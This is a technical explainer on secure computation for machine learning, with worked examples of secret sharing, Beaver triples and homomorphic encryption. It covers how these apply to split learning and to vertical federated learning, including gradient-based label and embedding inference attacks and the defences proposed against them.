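Secret sharing needs no key. Take two servers that both know the weights, and do all arithmetic modulo 97, so that −1 becomes 96. The client picks two random numbers, 50 and 30, and sends them to the first server. It sends the second server whatever is needed to make up the embedding: 2 − 50 = 49 and 96 − 30 = 66. Each server applies the weights to its own shares:

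- First server: 3 × 50 + 4 × 30 = 270, which is 76 modulo 97.
- Second server: 3 × 49 + 4 × 66 = 411, which is 23 modulo 97.

The two results add up to 76 + 23 = 99, which is 2 modulo 97. The servers did not have to communicate, because addition and multiplication by a known number work the same way on the shares as on the whole value.

The first server learns nothing about the embedding from the pair (50, 30). For every possible embedding, there is exactly one pair that the second server could hold, and all these pairs are equally likely. More computing power would not help the first server, whereas it could eventually break Paillier or CKKS. But if the servers combine their shares, they can read the embedding immediately. The client can act as one of the servers, so that only one outside party holds a share.

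With more parties, additive shares like these stay secret as long as one party refuses to cooperate, but the result is lost if one party disappears. Shamir's secret sharing can tolerate missing parties. To share the number 2 among three parties, the client picks a random line that equals 2 at u = 0, such as 2 + 10u, and gives the parties its values at u = 1, 2 and 3, which are 12, 22 and 32. Any two parties can reconstruct the line and find the 2, but a single point reveals nothing about it. A curve of higher degree raises the number of parties needed to recover the number.

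### Multiplying when the weights are secret too

If the weights are also split into shares, neither server can do the multiplication alone, because the product of two sums contains cross terms that combine one server's share of the weight with the other's share of the embedding. *Efficient Multiparty Protocols Using Circuit Randomization* (Beaver, 1992) solved this by having the parties multiply random numbers in advance and correct the result later.

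Before the embedding arrives, the servers obtain shares of two random numbers, a and b, and of their product c = ab. This is a Beaver triple, and neither server knows any of the three numbers. To multiply a shared embedding value z by a shared weight w, the servers follow the steps described by Evans, Kolesnikov and Rosulek (2018) in *A Pragmatic Introduction to Secure Multi-Party Computation*:

1. Each server subtracts its share of a from its share of z, and its share of b from its share of w.
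2. The servers exchange these differences and add them up, so both learn δ = z − a and ε = w − b.
3. Each server computes its share of the product from the identity zw = (δ + a)(ε + b) = δε + δb + εa + c.

The last step needs no communication because δ and ε are now public, and the servers have shares of a, b and c. Only one server adds the δε term, since otherwise it would count twice.

The following table shows how to multiply the embedding value 2 by the weight 3, again modulo 97. The triple is a = 10, b = 20 and c = 200, which is 6 modulo 97.

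| Value | First server | Second server | Sum modulo 97 |
|---|---|---|---|
| z | 50 | 49 | 2 |
| w | 80 | 20 | 3 |
| a | 60 | 47 | 10 |
| b | 33 | 84 | 20 |
| c | 90 | 13 | 6 |
| δ = z − a | 87 | 2 | 89 |
| ε = w − b | 47 | 33 | 80 |
| zw | 9 | 94 | 6 |

Neither 89 nor 80 reveals anything, because a and b are random and unknown to both servers. This holds only if the servers use each triple once. If they used the same a for another embedding value z′, subtracting the two public differences would give z − z′.

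Most of the work is making the triples, which the servers can do before they have any data. Each server then sends two numbers per multiplication. The servers can send the numbers for all the multiplications in a layer in one round, but they need that layer's result before they can start the next.

### Turning a ciphertext into shares

Protocols often use homomorphic encryption for one step and secret sharing for the next. *BLINDFL* (Fu, Xue and colleagues, 2022), a system for vertical federated learning, uses a random mask to switch between them. Each party has its own key pair and gives the other party the public key.

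In the Paillier example, the server ended up with 72, an encryption of 2 that only the client could decrypt. Before returning it, the server picks a random mask, say 20, and subtracts it under encryption. The client then decrypts 2 − 20 = −18, which is 17 modulo 35. The server keeps 20 and the client keeps 17 as shares of the result, since 20 + 17 = 37, or 2 modulo 35. Neither party learns the result, because the server cannot decrypt and the client sees only the masked value.

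The mask has to come from the whole range of possible values. If the client knew that the server only picked masks from 0 to 5, the number 17 would narrow the result down to six possibilities.

### Why activation functions are harder

The tools described so far handle linear layers, which only multiply by weights and add. A network also needs activation functions between these layers, because a chain of linear layers is equivalent to a single one. The most common is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero.

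ReLU cannot be applied to each share separately. Modulo 97, the numbers 0 to 48 can represent themselves and 49 to 96 can represent −48 to −1. The result 2 is positive, so ReLU should keep it. But if each server applied ReLU to its own share, the first would treat 76 as −21 and replace it with 0, the second would keep 23, and the total would be 23 instead of 2.

To find the sign, the servers have to compute whether their shares add up to more than 97, which can depend on every digit of both shares. They can convert the number into shares of its individual bits and compare those, but each logical "and" of two secret bits uses up a triple, and the carries from one bit to the next take several rounds. Another option is Yao's garbled circuit, in which one party encrypts the truth table of every logic gate and the other can decrypt only one row of each.

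Softmax turns a list of scores into probabilities by replacing each score zᵢ with e^zᵢ / Σⱼ e^zⱼ, which requires exponentials and a division. Fenaux, Xie and colleagues (2026) explain in *Private Vertical Federated Inference for Time-Series* that programs that compute on shares usually approximate both through repeated additions and multiplications, with many messages between the parties. They cite earlier work in which activation functions took up to 93% of prediction time.

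Homomorphic encryption has a similar problem. CKKS offers only additions, multiplications and rotations, so the server has to replace ReLU and softmax with polynomials. These use up multiplicative depth and are accurate only over a limited range. For example, Cheon and colleagues computed the logistic function σ(z) with a Taylor polynomial of degree seven. At z = 1 it gives 0.731, which is correct to three decimals, but at z = 4 it gives −1.15 instead of 0.98.

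### Function secret sharing and functional encryption

Function secret sharing makes comparisons more efficient by splitting the function instead of the data. A simple way to do this is to write the function out as a table and split every entry into two shares, one for each server. Both servers then look up the same row, and each gets a share of the answer. Function secret sharing compresses these tables into short keys, which works well for simple functions such as testing whether a number is negative.

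The servers must not see which row they are looking up, so they add a random number r to the secret value z and reveal only z + r. Whoever prepares the keys shifts the table by r to compensate. Each comparison then takes a single round of messages, but it needs a new r and a new pair of keys, which someone has to prepare without either server learning r.

Functional encryption lets the computing party read the result. The owner of the master key issues a key for the weights (3, 4). With this key and the encrypted embedding, the server gets 2 but learns nothing else about the embedding. This is convenient if the server has to continue with ordinary layers, since it can apply ReLU directly.

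However, the results can reveal the embedding. Suppose the server also gets a key for the weights (1, 1), which gives the result 1. It now has two equations, 3z₁ + 4z₂ = 2 and z₁ + z₂ = 1, and the only solution is (2, −1). The server can therefore recover the whole embedding from any layer that has as many independent sets of weights as the embedding has numbers.

### What a security proof promises

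*How To Simulate It* (Lindell, 2017) sets out the standard definition of security for semi-honest parties. A party's view consists of its input, its random choices and the messages it receives. A protocol is secure if an efficient program, called the simulator, can use only the party's own input and output to produce a view that no efficient test can distinguish from the real one. The party then learns nothing from the messages that it could not have worked out from its input and output.

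In the Paillier example, the server's view consists of its weights and the ciphertexts 53 and 187, and it gets no output. The simulator isn't given the embedding, so it encrypts two zeros instead. An efficient test that could distinguish these encryptions from the real ciphertexts would break the encryption. For secret sharing, the simulator can replace the first server's shares with two random numbers.

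The client's view includes the ciphertext that the server returns. The simulator gets the client's output, 2, and encrypts it with new randomness. The resulting ciphertext matches the real one only if the server multiplied its answer by a new random factor. If the server skipped that step, the proof would fail, because the client could use the old random factor to test guesses at the weights.

The definition puts no limit on what the output reveals, because the simulator gets the output too. A client that submits the embeddings (1, 0) and (0, 1) gets back 3 and 4, which are the server's weights, even though the protocol satisfies the definition. Likewise, a feature party that received the gradient σ(z) − y from a provably secure protocol could still read the label from the gradient's sign.

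## Encrypting the cut layer in split learning

The U-shaped arrangement suits CKKS because the client computes the last layers itself. The server can return an encrypted result for the client to decrypt, and the client can compute softmax, which CKKS can only approximate. Khan, Nguyen and Michalas (2023), in *Split Ways*, used this arrangement to train a network on electrocardiograms (ECGs). Some parts of an ECG embedding look almost the same as the original heartbeat when plotted, so a server that receives it unencrypted hardly needs a decoder to recover the heartbeat. Differential privacy, which adds enough noise to limit the effect of any one record on the output, was a poor alternative. In an earlier experiment cited in *Split Ways*, its strongest setting reduced accuracy from 98.9% to 50%.

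### One training step

The network has only 2,061 parameters. The client's bottom model has two convolutional layers, which slide small filters along the signal and turn a heartbeat of 128 readings into an embedding of 256 numbers. The server has a single fully connected layer, in which every output depends on every input. This layer computes five scores, one for each type of heartbeat.

Before training, the client generates the CKKS keys, sends the server the public key and keeps the secret key. The two agree on the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, and on the number of heartbeats per batch. One step with a batch of four then goes as follows:

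1. The client computes the embeddings Z, with one row per heartbeat, and encrypts them. The server sees only ciphertexts.
2. The server computes the scores U = ZW + b on the ciphertexts and returns them, still encrypted. Its own weights W and constants b are unencrypted.
3. The client decrypts U, applies softmax and computes the loss L. The server sees none of this.
4. The client computes the gradients ∂L/∂U and ∂L/∂W. The server receives both unencrypted.
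5. The server updates W and b, computes ∂L/∂Z from ∂L/∂U and W, and sends it to the client. All these values are unencrypted.
6. The client uses ∂L/∂Z to update its bottom model.

In ordinary split learning, the server computes ∂L/∂W from the embeddings. Here it has only encrypted embeddings, so the gradient and the updated weights would also be encrypted, and every further step would use more multiplicative depth. Khan and colleagues avoid this by having the client compute ∂L/∂W, but they acknowledge that sending it leaks information about the embeddings.

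### How the gradients reveal the embedding

For a single record, each entry of ∂L/∂W is one embedding value multiplied by the gradient for one score. The client also sends that gradient, so the server can recover the embedding by division, the same method that revealed a patient's age in horizontal learning.

Nguyen, Khan and Michalas (2023), in *Split Without a Leak*, showed that the server can similarly estimate the embedding of a batch. The server has the client use batches of five, so that ∂L/∂U is a square matrix with five records and five scores, then multiplies ∂L/∂W by the inverse of that matrix. In their test, the result closely resembled the real embedding, and parts of it resembled the client's heartbeats.

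Khan and colleagues used batches of four, so a semi-honest server could recover every embedding exactly without asking the client to change anything. For each of the 256 positions in the embedding, the server has five equations, one per score, and one unknown per record. Adding the same amount to all five scores does not change the softmax output, so the five gradients for a record always sum to zero and one equation is redundant. The remaining four equations can determine at most four unknowns, which is enough for a batch of four unless one record's gradients happen to be a linear combination of the others'.

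The server can also read the labels, which the U-shaped arrangement was supposed to hide. As in vertical learning, only the correct class has a negative gradient in ∂L/∂U, so the signs reveal the type of every heartbeat.

### Two attempts to repair the backward pass

In Nguyen and colleagues' revised protocol, the client sends only ∂L/∂U. The server multiplies it by the encrypted embeddings to get an encrypted ∂L/∂W, then subtracts this from an encrypted copy of its weights. To stop encryption noise from building up, the server masks the new weights and sends them to the client, which decrypts and returns them. The server then removes the mask.

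The revised protocol still has two problems. The server receives ∂L/∂U unencrypted, so it can still read the labels. It also knows its weights before and after each update, and their difference divided by the learning rate is ∂L/∂W, which the protocol was meant to hide. CKKS errors blur this difference, perhaps considerably, because the small learning rate makes each update small. Nguyen and colleagues did not run their attack on the revised protocol, so it is unclear how much of the embedding the server could recover. The client could prevent this leak by returning a fresh encryption of the weights instead of the decrypted values, but the server would then have to multiply two ciphertexts in the next step.

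The revised protocol also fails to protect the server's weights, although Nguyen and colleagues assume that the client may want them. The client knows the embeddings, the decrypted scores and how each step changes the weights, so after enough heartbeats it can solve for W and b.

*A More Secure Split* (Khan, Nguyen and Michalas, 2023) keeps the original backward pass, so the client still sends both gradients. It adds ordinary public-key encryption, digital signatures and timestamps to the messages, so an outsider on the network can't read them, or alter or replay them unnoticed. The paper claims security against a malicious adversary, but its proof assumes that the adversary colludes with neither the client nor the server. The server decrypts the gradients with its own key and can still recover the embeddings.

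### Accuracy, time and traffic

Khan and colleagues tested *Split Ways* on 26,490 heartbeats of five types from the MIT-BIH arrhythmia database, half for training and half for testing. The next table gives the results after ten passes through the training data. The ring size is the number of coefficients in a CKKS polynomial, and the moduli are the factors of q, given in bits.

| Ring size | Moduli (bits) | Scale | Accuracy | Time per pass | Traffic per pass |
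|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No encryption | – | – | 88.06% | 8.56 s | 33 MB |
| 8,192 | 60, 40, 40, 60 | 2⁴⁰ | 85.31% | 50,318 s | 37.84 TB |
| 8,192 | 40, 21, 21, 40 | 2²¹ | 80.63% | 48,946 s | 22.42 TB |
| 4,096 | 40, 20, 20 | 2²¹ | 85.41% | 14,946 s | 4.49 TB |
| 4,096 | 40, 20, 40 | 2²⁰ | 80.78% | 18,129 s | 4.57 TB |
| 2,048 | 18, 18, 18 | 2¹⁶ | 22.65% | 5,018 s | 0.58 TB |

The best encrypted run lost 2.65 percentage points of accuracy. Its ten passes took about 42 hours, compared with less than a minute and a half without encryption. Traffic rose about 136,000-fold, to roughly 340 MB per heartbeat, which Khan and colleagues estimated from the first ten batches. They ran both parties on one computer. Over a one-gigabit-per-second connection, the transfers would add ten hours to each pass.

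The 2.65-point loss in accuracy is a favourable figure. Khan and colleagues had already simplified the network to make encryption practical, removing a fully connected layer from a model that reached 98.9% accuracy. For a version with a 512-number embedding, *A More Secure Split* reports accuracy of 92.84% without encryption and at most 84.69% with it, a loss of at least eight points. On PTB-XL, a larger ECG collection, the loss was 2.26 points, but the unencrypted network was only 67.68% accurate.

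It is also hard to tell how much of the loss comes from CKKS, because the encrypted runs used a simpler update rule on the server than the unencrypted ones. Nor does accuracy closely follow precision. *A More Secure Split* also tested batch encryption, which packs the same embedding position from several heartbeats into one ciphertext. This lowered the accuracy of the best parameter set from 85.41% to 79.00%, but raised that of the second set in the table from 80.63% to 84.36%. Differences of a few points may partly be chance. The effect of the smallest parameter set is clearer, since without batch encryption it left the network barely better than guessing.

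Batch encryption made training 23 to 35% faster and cut traffic by a factor of up to 13. Nguyen and colleagues also used it in their revised protocol, which reached 83.49% accuracy and needed 8,101 seconds and 240 GB per pass. They report that this is six times faster than *Split Ways*, with almost 160 times less traffic, but they compare it with the slowest parameter set in the table. Compared with the most accurate set, it is 1.8 times faster and uses 19 times less traffic. Larger batches reduce the overhead further, but accuracy fell to 62% with 64 heartbeats per batch.

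### Can encryption work for deep split networks?

Zhu and colleagues, who designed the SDAR attack, argue that homomorphic encryption can hardly be used in split learning, especially for deep networks. They say the server would have to run the forward pass, compute the loss and run the backward pass entirely on ciphertexts, which would require approximating the activation functions and take too long.

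The ECG protocols disprove part of this. In the U-shaped arrangement, the client computes the loss on unencrypted values, and a server with one linear layer needs no activation function. But these protocols avoid the difficulty by giving the server very little computation. Its layer takes 1,280 multiplications per heartbeat, while the client's convolutional layers take roughly 55,000. The server in *Split Ways* has 1,285 parameters, about twice as many as the 650-parameter server that Zhu and colleagues dismissed as impractical.

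The client would be better off training alone, since Khan and colleagues trained the whole network on one machine in 4.8 seconds per pass, with the same accuracy as unencrypted split learning and without exposing any data to a server. A server would be more useful if several clients could train one network through it, but these protocols support only one client. *A More Secure Split* notes that extending them would require encryption that works across several clients' keys.

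### Encrypting the server's weights as well

In *CURE*, Kanpak, Shabbir and colleagues (2026) tackle the harder task of running several layers under encryption. They also reverse the usual order, so the server runs the first layers and the client runs the last ones. Their design is for a client that wants to store its large dataset, such as a collection of genomes, elsewhere but keep the labels to itself. The client can leave the features unencrypted on the server or encrypt them too, which takes more computation. A genome can identify a person by itself, so many clients would need to encrypt the features.

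At the start, the server encrypts its weights with the client's public key. A training step then works like this:

1. The server runs its layers on the features, using the encrypted weights, and sends the encrypted output to the client.
2. The client decrypts the output, runs the remaining layers, computes the loss and updates its own weights.
3. The client encrypts the gradient for the server's output and sends it back.
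4. The server computes the gradients for its weights and updates them, all under encryption.

The client never returns a decrypted value, so the server has no readable gradients to divide or weights to compare. The security proof is short because the server gets no output, which lets a simulator replace everything the client sends with encryptions of random numbers. The proof covers only a semi-honest server.

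The table compares what the server can learn in the three designs.

| | *Split Ways* and *A More Secure Split* | *Split Without a Leak* | *CURE* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server's weights | Readable | Readable after each update | Encrypted |
| Gradients for the server's output | Readable | Readable | Encrypted |
| Gradients for the server's weights | Readable | Encrypted, but the change in the weights gives an estimate | Encrypted |
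| Labels | Follow from the gradients | Follow from the gradients | Hidden |
| Client's data | Embeddings follow from the gradients | Embeddings may partly follow from the weights | Features readable or encrypted, as the client chooses |

This protection requires much more encrypted computation. The server replaces ReLU with a polynomial of degree three, so each encrypted layer uses about three multiplicative levels, one for the weights and two for the polynomial.

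On PTB-XL, with 40 processor cores, one pass took 0.73 hours when the server ran only the first layer and 2.63 hours when it ran all five, counting pooling steps as layers. With six cores, the fully encrypted version took 18.9 hours, slightly less than the 20.15 hours that *Love or Hate?* (Khan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) reported for a single encrypted layer. Kanpak and colleagues therefore made encrypted layers much faster, but training the same kind of network without encryption takes around ten seconds per pass.

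Their results for the client are more useful for settling the dispute, because they show when handing layers to the server saves the client work. The next table gives times for PTB-XL and for LeNet, a small image network, at a ring size of 8,192. Kanpak and colleagues call these end-to-end times, but they must leave out the server's work, because they fall as the server takes on more of the slow encrypted layers.

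| Layers on the server | ECG network | LeNet |
|---|---|---|
| None (the client trains alone) | 22.0 s | 23.0 s |
| 2 | 46.3 s | 37.1 s |
| 3 | 27.2 s | 15.4 s |
| 4 | 13.0 s | – |
| 5 | 5.6 s | 8.0 s |
| 9 | – | 2.3 s |

When the server runs two layers, the client does more work than if it trained alone, because encrypting and decrypting take more computation than those layers would. For the ECG network, the client saves time only when the server runs at least four of the five layers. A useful split therefore requires the server to run many layers on encrypted data, which Zhu and colleagues considered impractical.

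*CURE* shows that the cut layer can be encrypted in small networks. Accuracy fell by less than one percentage point in all four networks tested. In LeNet, for example, it fell from 98.95% to 98.76%. These figures come from unencrypted training with simulated CKKS noise and only two layers on the server. Kanpak and colleagues checked the simulation against three passes of real encrypted training and found very small errors.

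There is much less evidence for larger networks. Kanpak and colleagues tested one ResNet block with three convolutional layers, and in their simulation the noise grew by a factor of 1.41 in a single pass. If every block did the same, the noise would be about 22 times larger after the nine blocks of a 20-layer ResNet. They did not train such a network, but they estimate that a single prediction with one would take 22 minutes. Zhu and colleagues' objection therefore still holds for the networks they attacked, though not for small networks with a powerful server and a client that can wait.

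The paper's largest claimed speed-up, 210 times over earlier encrypted training, compares a run on 40 cores with only the first layer encrypted to an older, fully encrypted run on 30 cores. With equal cores and full encryption, the reported speed-up is 122 times. Both figures are for MNIST, which has 60,000 training images of handwritten digits. The paper reports 1.476 seconds per image. At that rate, a pass through all the training images would take about 25 hours, but the paper gives 3.17 hours. The shorter time must refer to fewer images or to several images processed together.

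### Choosing the split point in advance

A bad split can leave the client worse off, so Kanpak and colleagues built an estimator that predicts the total time for each possible split by adding the server's computing time, the client's computing time and the time needed to send ciphertexts. It then picks the fastest split that fits within the client's limits on time and memory.

Most of the server's time goes on rotations. For a fully connected layer with a inputs and b outputs, both rounded up to powers of two, the estimator counts

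(a × b) / (N/2) × log₂ b

rotations, where N is the ring size. Take the MNIST network, whose first two fully connected layers go from 784 numbers to 128 and from 128 to 32. With N = 8,192, the first layer needs 1,024 × 128 / 4,096 × 7 = 224 rotations, while the second needs only 128 × 32 / 4,096 × 5 = 5. This fits the measured times reasonably well: encrypting only the first layer took 1.476 seconds per image, and encrypting the whole network took 1.929. A wide first layer is therefore expensive for the server even when the rest of the network is small.

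The estimator also tracks multiplicative depth to predict when the server will have to bootstrap. Its predicted times were within 5% of the real ones for every network and split listed, but Kanpak and colleagues estimated some of these errors from the trend at other split points instead of measuring them. *Privacy preserving split learning* (Shabbir, 2026), a master's thesis at Bilkent University, describes the same approach with more emphasis on noise. Its estimator predicts how noise grows with the architecture and the split, so a user doesn't have to test each split to rule out those that would make the results too inaccurate.

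The ring size limits how far such predictions carry over from small networks. A longer chain of multiplications needs a larger modulus q, and *A More Secure Split* explains that the ring must grow with q to keep the same security. A larger ring makes every operation slower, so timings at a fixed ring size of 8,192 may understate how long a deep encrypted part takes to run.

### Function secret sharing and functional encryption at the cut layer

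*A Taxonomy of Attacks and Defenses in Split Learning* (2025) lists function secret sharing and homomorphic encryption as ways to compute securely on the client's embeddings. *Split Happens* (2025) presents one protocol that uses function secret sharing. The general method needs two servers. The client sends its masked embedding to both, and each server computes a share of the result. In a U-shaped network, the client adds the two shares and finishes the prediction.

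The servers can apply ReLU without the polynomials that use up levels in CKKS, which makes it easier to give them more than one layer. But the client has to trust the servers not to collude, since their two keys together would reveal the mask. Training also needs new keys at every step. Zhu and colleagues argue that secure multiparty computation in general would add enough computing and traffic to cancel out the efficiency that split learning is meant to provide.

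Masking prevents feature-space hijacking because a server that receives only embeddings masked afresh each time has just random numbers, which cannot train the attack's discriminator. The server can still spoil the training by returning false results, but it cannot use them to steer the client's model toward a chosen target. CKKS gives the same protection if the server cannot recover the embeddings in some other way. In *Split Ways*, a malicious server could recover them from the gradients, train its discriminator as usual and return any ∂L/∂Z it chose. A protocol based on function secret sharing would have the same weakness if the client returned both gradients unmasked.

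PPSFL, a scheme for combined split and federated learning, uses functional encryption instead. This lets the server read its first layer's output and then run its remaining layers at normal speed, so depth is no longer a problem. However, the weights change with every training step, so the holder of the master key has to keep issuing new keys.

Even when the first layer has too few outputs for the server to solve for the client's embedding, the server can still read that layer's output, which is itself an embedding from one layer deeper in the network. It could train a simulator and decoder on this output, as SDAR does at an ordinary cut layer. Functional encryption used in this way therefore protects the client about as well as moving the cut one layer later, but the client does not have to compute that layer.

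## Hiding local models and other clients' embeddings in vertical federated learning

In vertical federated learning, encryption can hide a feature party's embeddings from the label holder and the returned gradients from the feature party. But the feature party still owns its bottom model and can run it on its own records.

When a feature party A and a label holder B train a logistic model together, B turns Z = X_A W_A + X_B W_B into a probability, where X is a party's features and W is its weights. Party A can compute X_A W_A alone. Training adjusts W_A to help predict the label, so X_A W_A is itself a rough prediction. Fu and colleagues, who designed the BlindFL system, tested this on w8a, a public dataset with 300 features, half of them held by each party. Party A's predictions had an AUC of about 0.9, 0.06 below the joint model's. (The AUC is the chance that a model scores a random positive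 record above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.) Party A made these predictions without reading any messages, so encrypting the messages would not have prevented the leak. Fu and colleagues therefore call the local bottom model the root cause of leakage in vertical learning.

Their argument is strongest for simple models like this one, where the bottom models do nearly all the predicting. *Revisiting Label Inference Attacks in Vertical Federated Learning* found that the top model does most of the predicting in deep networks. A feature party therefore needs something more in those networks, such as the labelled records used in model completion.

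### Labels from an averaged gradient

The gradient that trains the bottom model can also reveal the missing information. *Batch Label Inference and Replacement Attacks in Black-Boxed Vertical Federated Learning* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2021) studies a protocol that encrypts every embedding and per-record gradient. A trusted third party holds the secret key. The feature party uses the encrypted values to compute the batch-averaged gradient for its own weights. It adds a random mask, has the third party decrypt the result, and removes the mask. It can read only one averaged gradient per batch, which developers often assume is safe to share.

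Suppose the last layer of the bottom model turns M numbers into C class scores, and the label holder adds up the parties' scores and applies softmax. For a batch of B records, the averaged gradient for that layer's weights is

Q = (1/B) · G A

Here A is the B × M matrix of numbers that enter the layer, and G is the C × B matrix of gradients for the class scores. The feature party knows Q and A, so only G is unknown. Each class gives M equations in B unknowns. If the rows of A are linearly independent, which requires a batch no larger than M, the feature party can solve for G exactly and read the labels from the signs of its entries.

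In a small case with a single yes-or-no score, two records enter the last layer as (1, 2) and (3, 1), and the averaged gradient is (0.75, 0). Multiplying by the batch size of 2 gives g₁ + 3g₂ = 1.5 and 2g₁ + g₂ = 0, where g₁ and g₂ are the gradients of the loss with respect to each record's score. The solution is g₁ = −0.3 and g₂ = 0.6, so the first record has label 1 and the second has label 0.

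With larger batches, many values of G fit. The party can then guess a label and the other party's scores for every record, compute the gradient those guesses would produce, and adjust them until it matches the real gradient. The party only needs to learn which entry of G is negative for each record, not the exact values. The next table gives the share of labels this attack recovered when each party held half of every image.

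| Batch size | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 97.7% | 99.9% |
| 512 | 93.4% | 96.9% |
| 2,048 | 89.3% | 92.2% |

Model completion reached at most 74.8% on CIFAR-10, even with 12 labelled images per class. However, it can also label people who arrive after training, while the gradient attack only recovers labels from the training data. A feature party using the gradient attack could still label new people by training a new model on the labels it has recovered.

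Liu, Zou and colleagues propose a defence that doesn't use cryptography. The label holder trains a small network to replace each real label with a mixture, such as half "dog" and half "cat", and another to convert the model's predictions back. A feature party that infers the mixtures learns little from them. But if it already knows a few real labels, it can work out the conversion, so the defence does not stop model completion.

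### What BlindFL hides, and from whom

BlindFL prevents both attacks by denying the feature party its own bottom model and the gradients that train it. Fu and colleagues set six requirements:

1. Party A must not see any embeddings, including its own, because it could use them to predict labels.
2. The label holder must not see embeddings that depend only on A's features, because similar embeddings point to similar people.
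3. Party A must not see gradients for any embeddings, because these reveal labels.
4. The label holder must not see gradients for embeddings that depend only on A's features.
5. Neither party may see the other's weights or their gradients, not even the signs or approximate sizes.
6. Party A must not see its own weights or their gradients, again including signs and sizes.

The second requirement also blocks the VENOM attack from *Stealing Split Learning Bottom Models by Recovering Embedding Geometry*, which needs readable embeddings.

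The label holder, B, may read Z, the sum of both parties' embeddings, because its top model takes Z as input. But if B also knew the weights of its own bottom model, W_B, it could subtract X_B W_B from Z and get A's embedding. So B can't be allowed to know W_B either.

### Splitting every weight between the parties

BlindFL replaces the two bottom models with one shared layer, which Fu and colleagues call MatMul. It splits each weight matrix into two random-looking shares:

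W_A = U_A + V_A and W_B = U_B + V_B

Party A holds U_A and V_B, and the label holder holds U_B and V_A, so each party has one share of its own weights and one of the other's. Each party encrypts its share of the other's weights with its own Paillier key and sends the encrypted copy to the other party. Party A then has a copy of V_A that only the label holder can decrypt, and the label holder has a copy of V_B that only A can decrypt.

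The forward pass goes as follows:

1. Party A multiplies its features by the encrypted V_A, subtracts a random mask ε_A and sends the result. The label holder decrypts X_A V_A − ε_A.
2. The label holder does the same with V_B and a mask ε_B, and A decrypts X_B V_B − ε_B.
3. Each party adds up what it has:
 P_A = X_A U_A + ε_A + (X_B V_B − ε_B)
 P_B = X_B U_B + ε_B + (X_A V_A − ε_A)
4. Party A sends P_A to the label holder, which computes Z = P_A + P_B.

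The masks cancel, leaving Z = X_A (U_A + V_A) + X_B (U_B + V_B) = X_A W_A + X_B W_B.

Suppose A's features are (1, 2), with U_A = (5, −4) and V_A = (−2, 3). The label holder has one feature, 4, with U_B = 7 and V_B = −5. The masks are ε_A = 10 and ε_B = 6. In the first step, A computes 1 × (−2) + 2 × 3 = 4 under encryption, and the label holder decrypts 4 − 10 = −6. In the other direction, A decrypts 4 × (−5) − 6 = −26. The partial results are

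P_A = (5 − 8) + 10 − 26 = −19
P_B = 28 + 6 − 6 = 28

and Z = 9. The real weights are W_A = (3, −1) and W_B = 2, so A's features contribute 1 and the label holder's contribute 8. Neither party sees these two numbers, and the top model receives only the 9.

In the backward pass, the label holder runs its top model normally and obtains ∇Z, the gradient of the loss with respect to Z. The weight gradients are ∇W_A = X_Aᵀ ∇Z and ∇W_B = X_Bᵀ ∇Z. With learning rate η, the parties update the shares like this:

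1. The label holder encrypts ∇Z and sends it to A.
2. Party A computes X_Aᵀ ∇Z under encryption and subtracts a random mask φ. The label holder decrypts ∇W_A − φ.
3. Party A replaces U_A with U_A − ηφ, and the label holder replaces V_A with V_A − η(∇W_A − φ). Their sum is W_A − η∇W_A, as in ordinary training.
4. The label holder sends A a fresh encryption of V_A. It also computes ∇W_B itself and replaces U_B with U_B − η∇W_B.

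If ∇Z is 0.5 and η is 0.1, then ∇W_A is (0.5, 1). With φ = (3, −2), the label holder decrypts (−2.5, 3). The new shares are U_A = (4.7, −3.8) and V_A = (−1.75, 2.7), which add up to (2.95, −1.1), the same weights ordinary training would give. The label holder's own share falls from 7 to 6.8.

Party A never sees a readable gradient, so it lacks the Q that the averaged-gradient attack needs. The label enumeration attack of Jiang and colleagues fails for the same reason.

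A second type of layer handles categories such as postcodes or product names, usually by giving each category its own row of trainable numbers in a table. BlindFL splits this table into shares too, and each party looks up its rows in an encrypted copy of the share it is missing. BlindFL hides even the label holder's own table from it, because the gradients for its rows would help it work out W_B.

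### Testing for leaks

Fu and colleagues repeated the label prediction test with BlindFL, letting the feature party predict from X_A U_A, the only part it can compute. The AUC fell to about 0.5, no better than guessing.

A simpler design, also tested, split W_A only at the start. Party A then received readable gradients and applied them to U_A, while V_A never changed. This failed because every training update went into U_A, so Party A could still predict labels accurately, even when V_A started out large. The gradients therefore have to be split as well.

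To test the gradients, they trained a network in the ordinary way, with a bottom model at A and several hidden layers between it and the loss. A could infer almost all the training labels by comparing the directions of its gradients, and adding layers to the top model did not prevent this. The tasks were binary, and gradient direction is a much better guide to the label with two classes than with ten.

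### Speed and accuracy

Fu and colleagues compared BlindFL with SecureML, an earlier system that secret-shares the features as well as the weights. Sharing the features hides which ones are zero, so SecureML has to process every zero. In BlindFL, each party holds its own features in plaintext and can skip the zeros. This matters because business records often have millions of possible features, only a few of which apply to any one person.

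The table gives the time, in seconds, for the matrix multiplications in one training batch of 128 records. The last column is for a version of SecureML in which a third party prepares the Beaver triples and must not collude with either of the other two parties.

| Dataset | Features | Average non-zero | BlindFL | SecureML | SecureML with third party |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a9a | 123 | 14 | 0.018 | 0.567 | 0.003 |
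| w8a | 300 | 12 | 0.021 | 1.214 | 0.016 |
| connect-4 | 126 | 42 | 1.114 | 5.703 | 0.008 |
| higgs | 28 | 28 | 0.066 | 0.178 | 0.002 |
| news20 | 62,000 | 80 | 1.817 | over 1,800 | 0.364 |
| avazu-app | 1 million | 14 | 0.038 | out of memory | 4.727 |
| Advertising data | 10 million | 12 | 0.034 | out of memory | 47.083 |

BlindFL was faster than the two-party version of SecureML on every dataset, and 58 times faster on w8a. On higgs, which has no zeros to skip, it was 2.7 times faster, although the paper's text gives a factor of about five. The version of SecureML that uses a third party was faster than BlindFL on the first five datasets, and 139 times faster on connect-4. Fu and colleagues argue that companies rarely have such a third party.

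For the advertising data, sending an encrypted weight for each of A's 5 million features would mean transferring about 2.5 GB with a 2,048-bit Paillier key. That would take at least two seconds on the 10-gigabit connection that Fu and colleagues used, but a batch took 0.034 seconds. Unless the timing leaves this step out, the parties probably exchanged only the weights for features that occurred in the batch. The label holder would then learn which of A's features occurred in it. The security proof does not cover this leak, because it assumes that the parties exchange gradients for all the weights.

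The running time depends mainly on the width of the shared layer. Doubling its number of outputs roughly doubled the time, while going from three layers to six added only 2%, because the label holder runs the later layers unencrypted. In *CURE*, by contrast, every additional layer on the server had to run under encryption.

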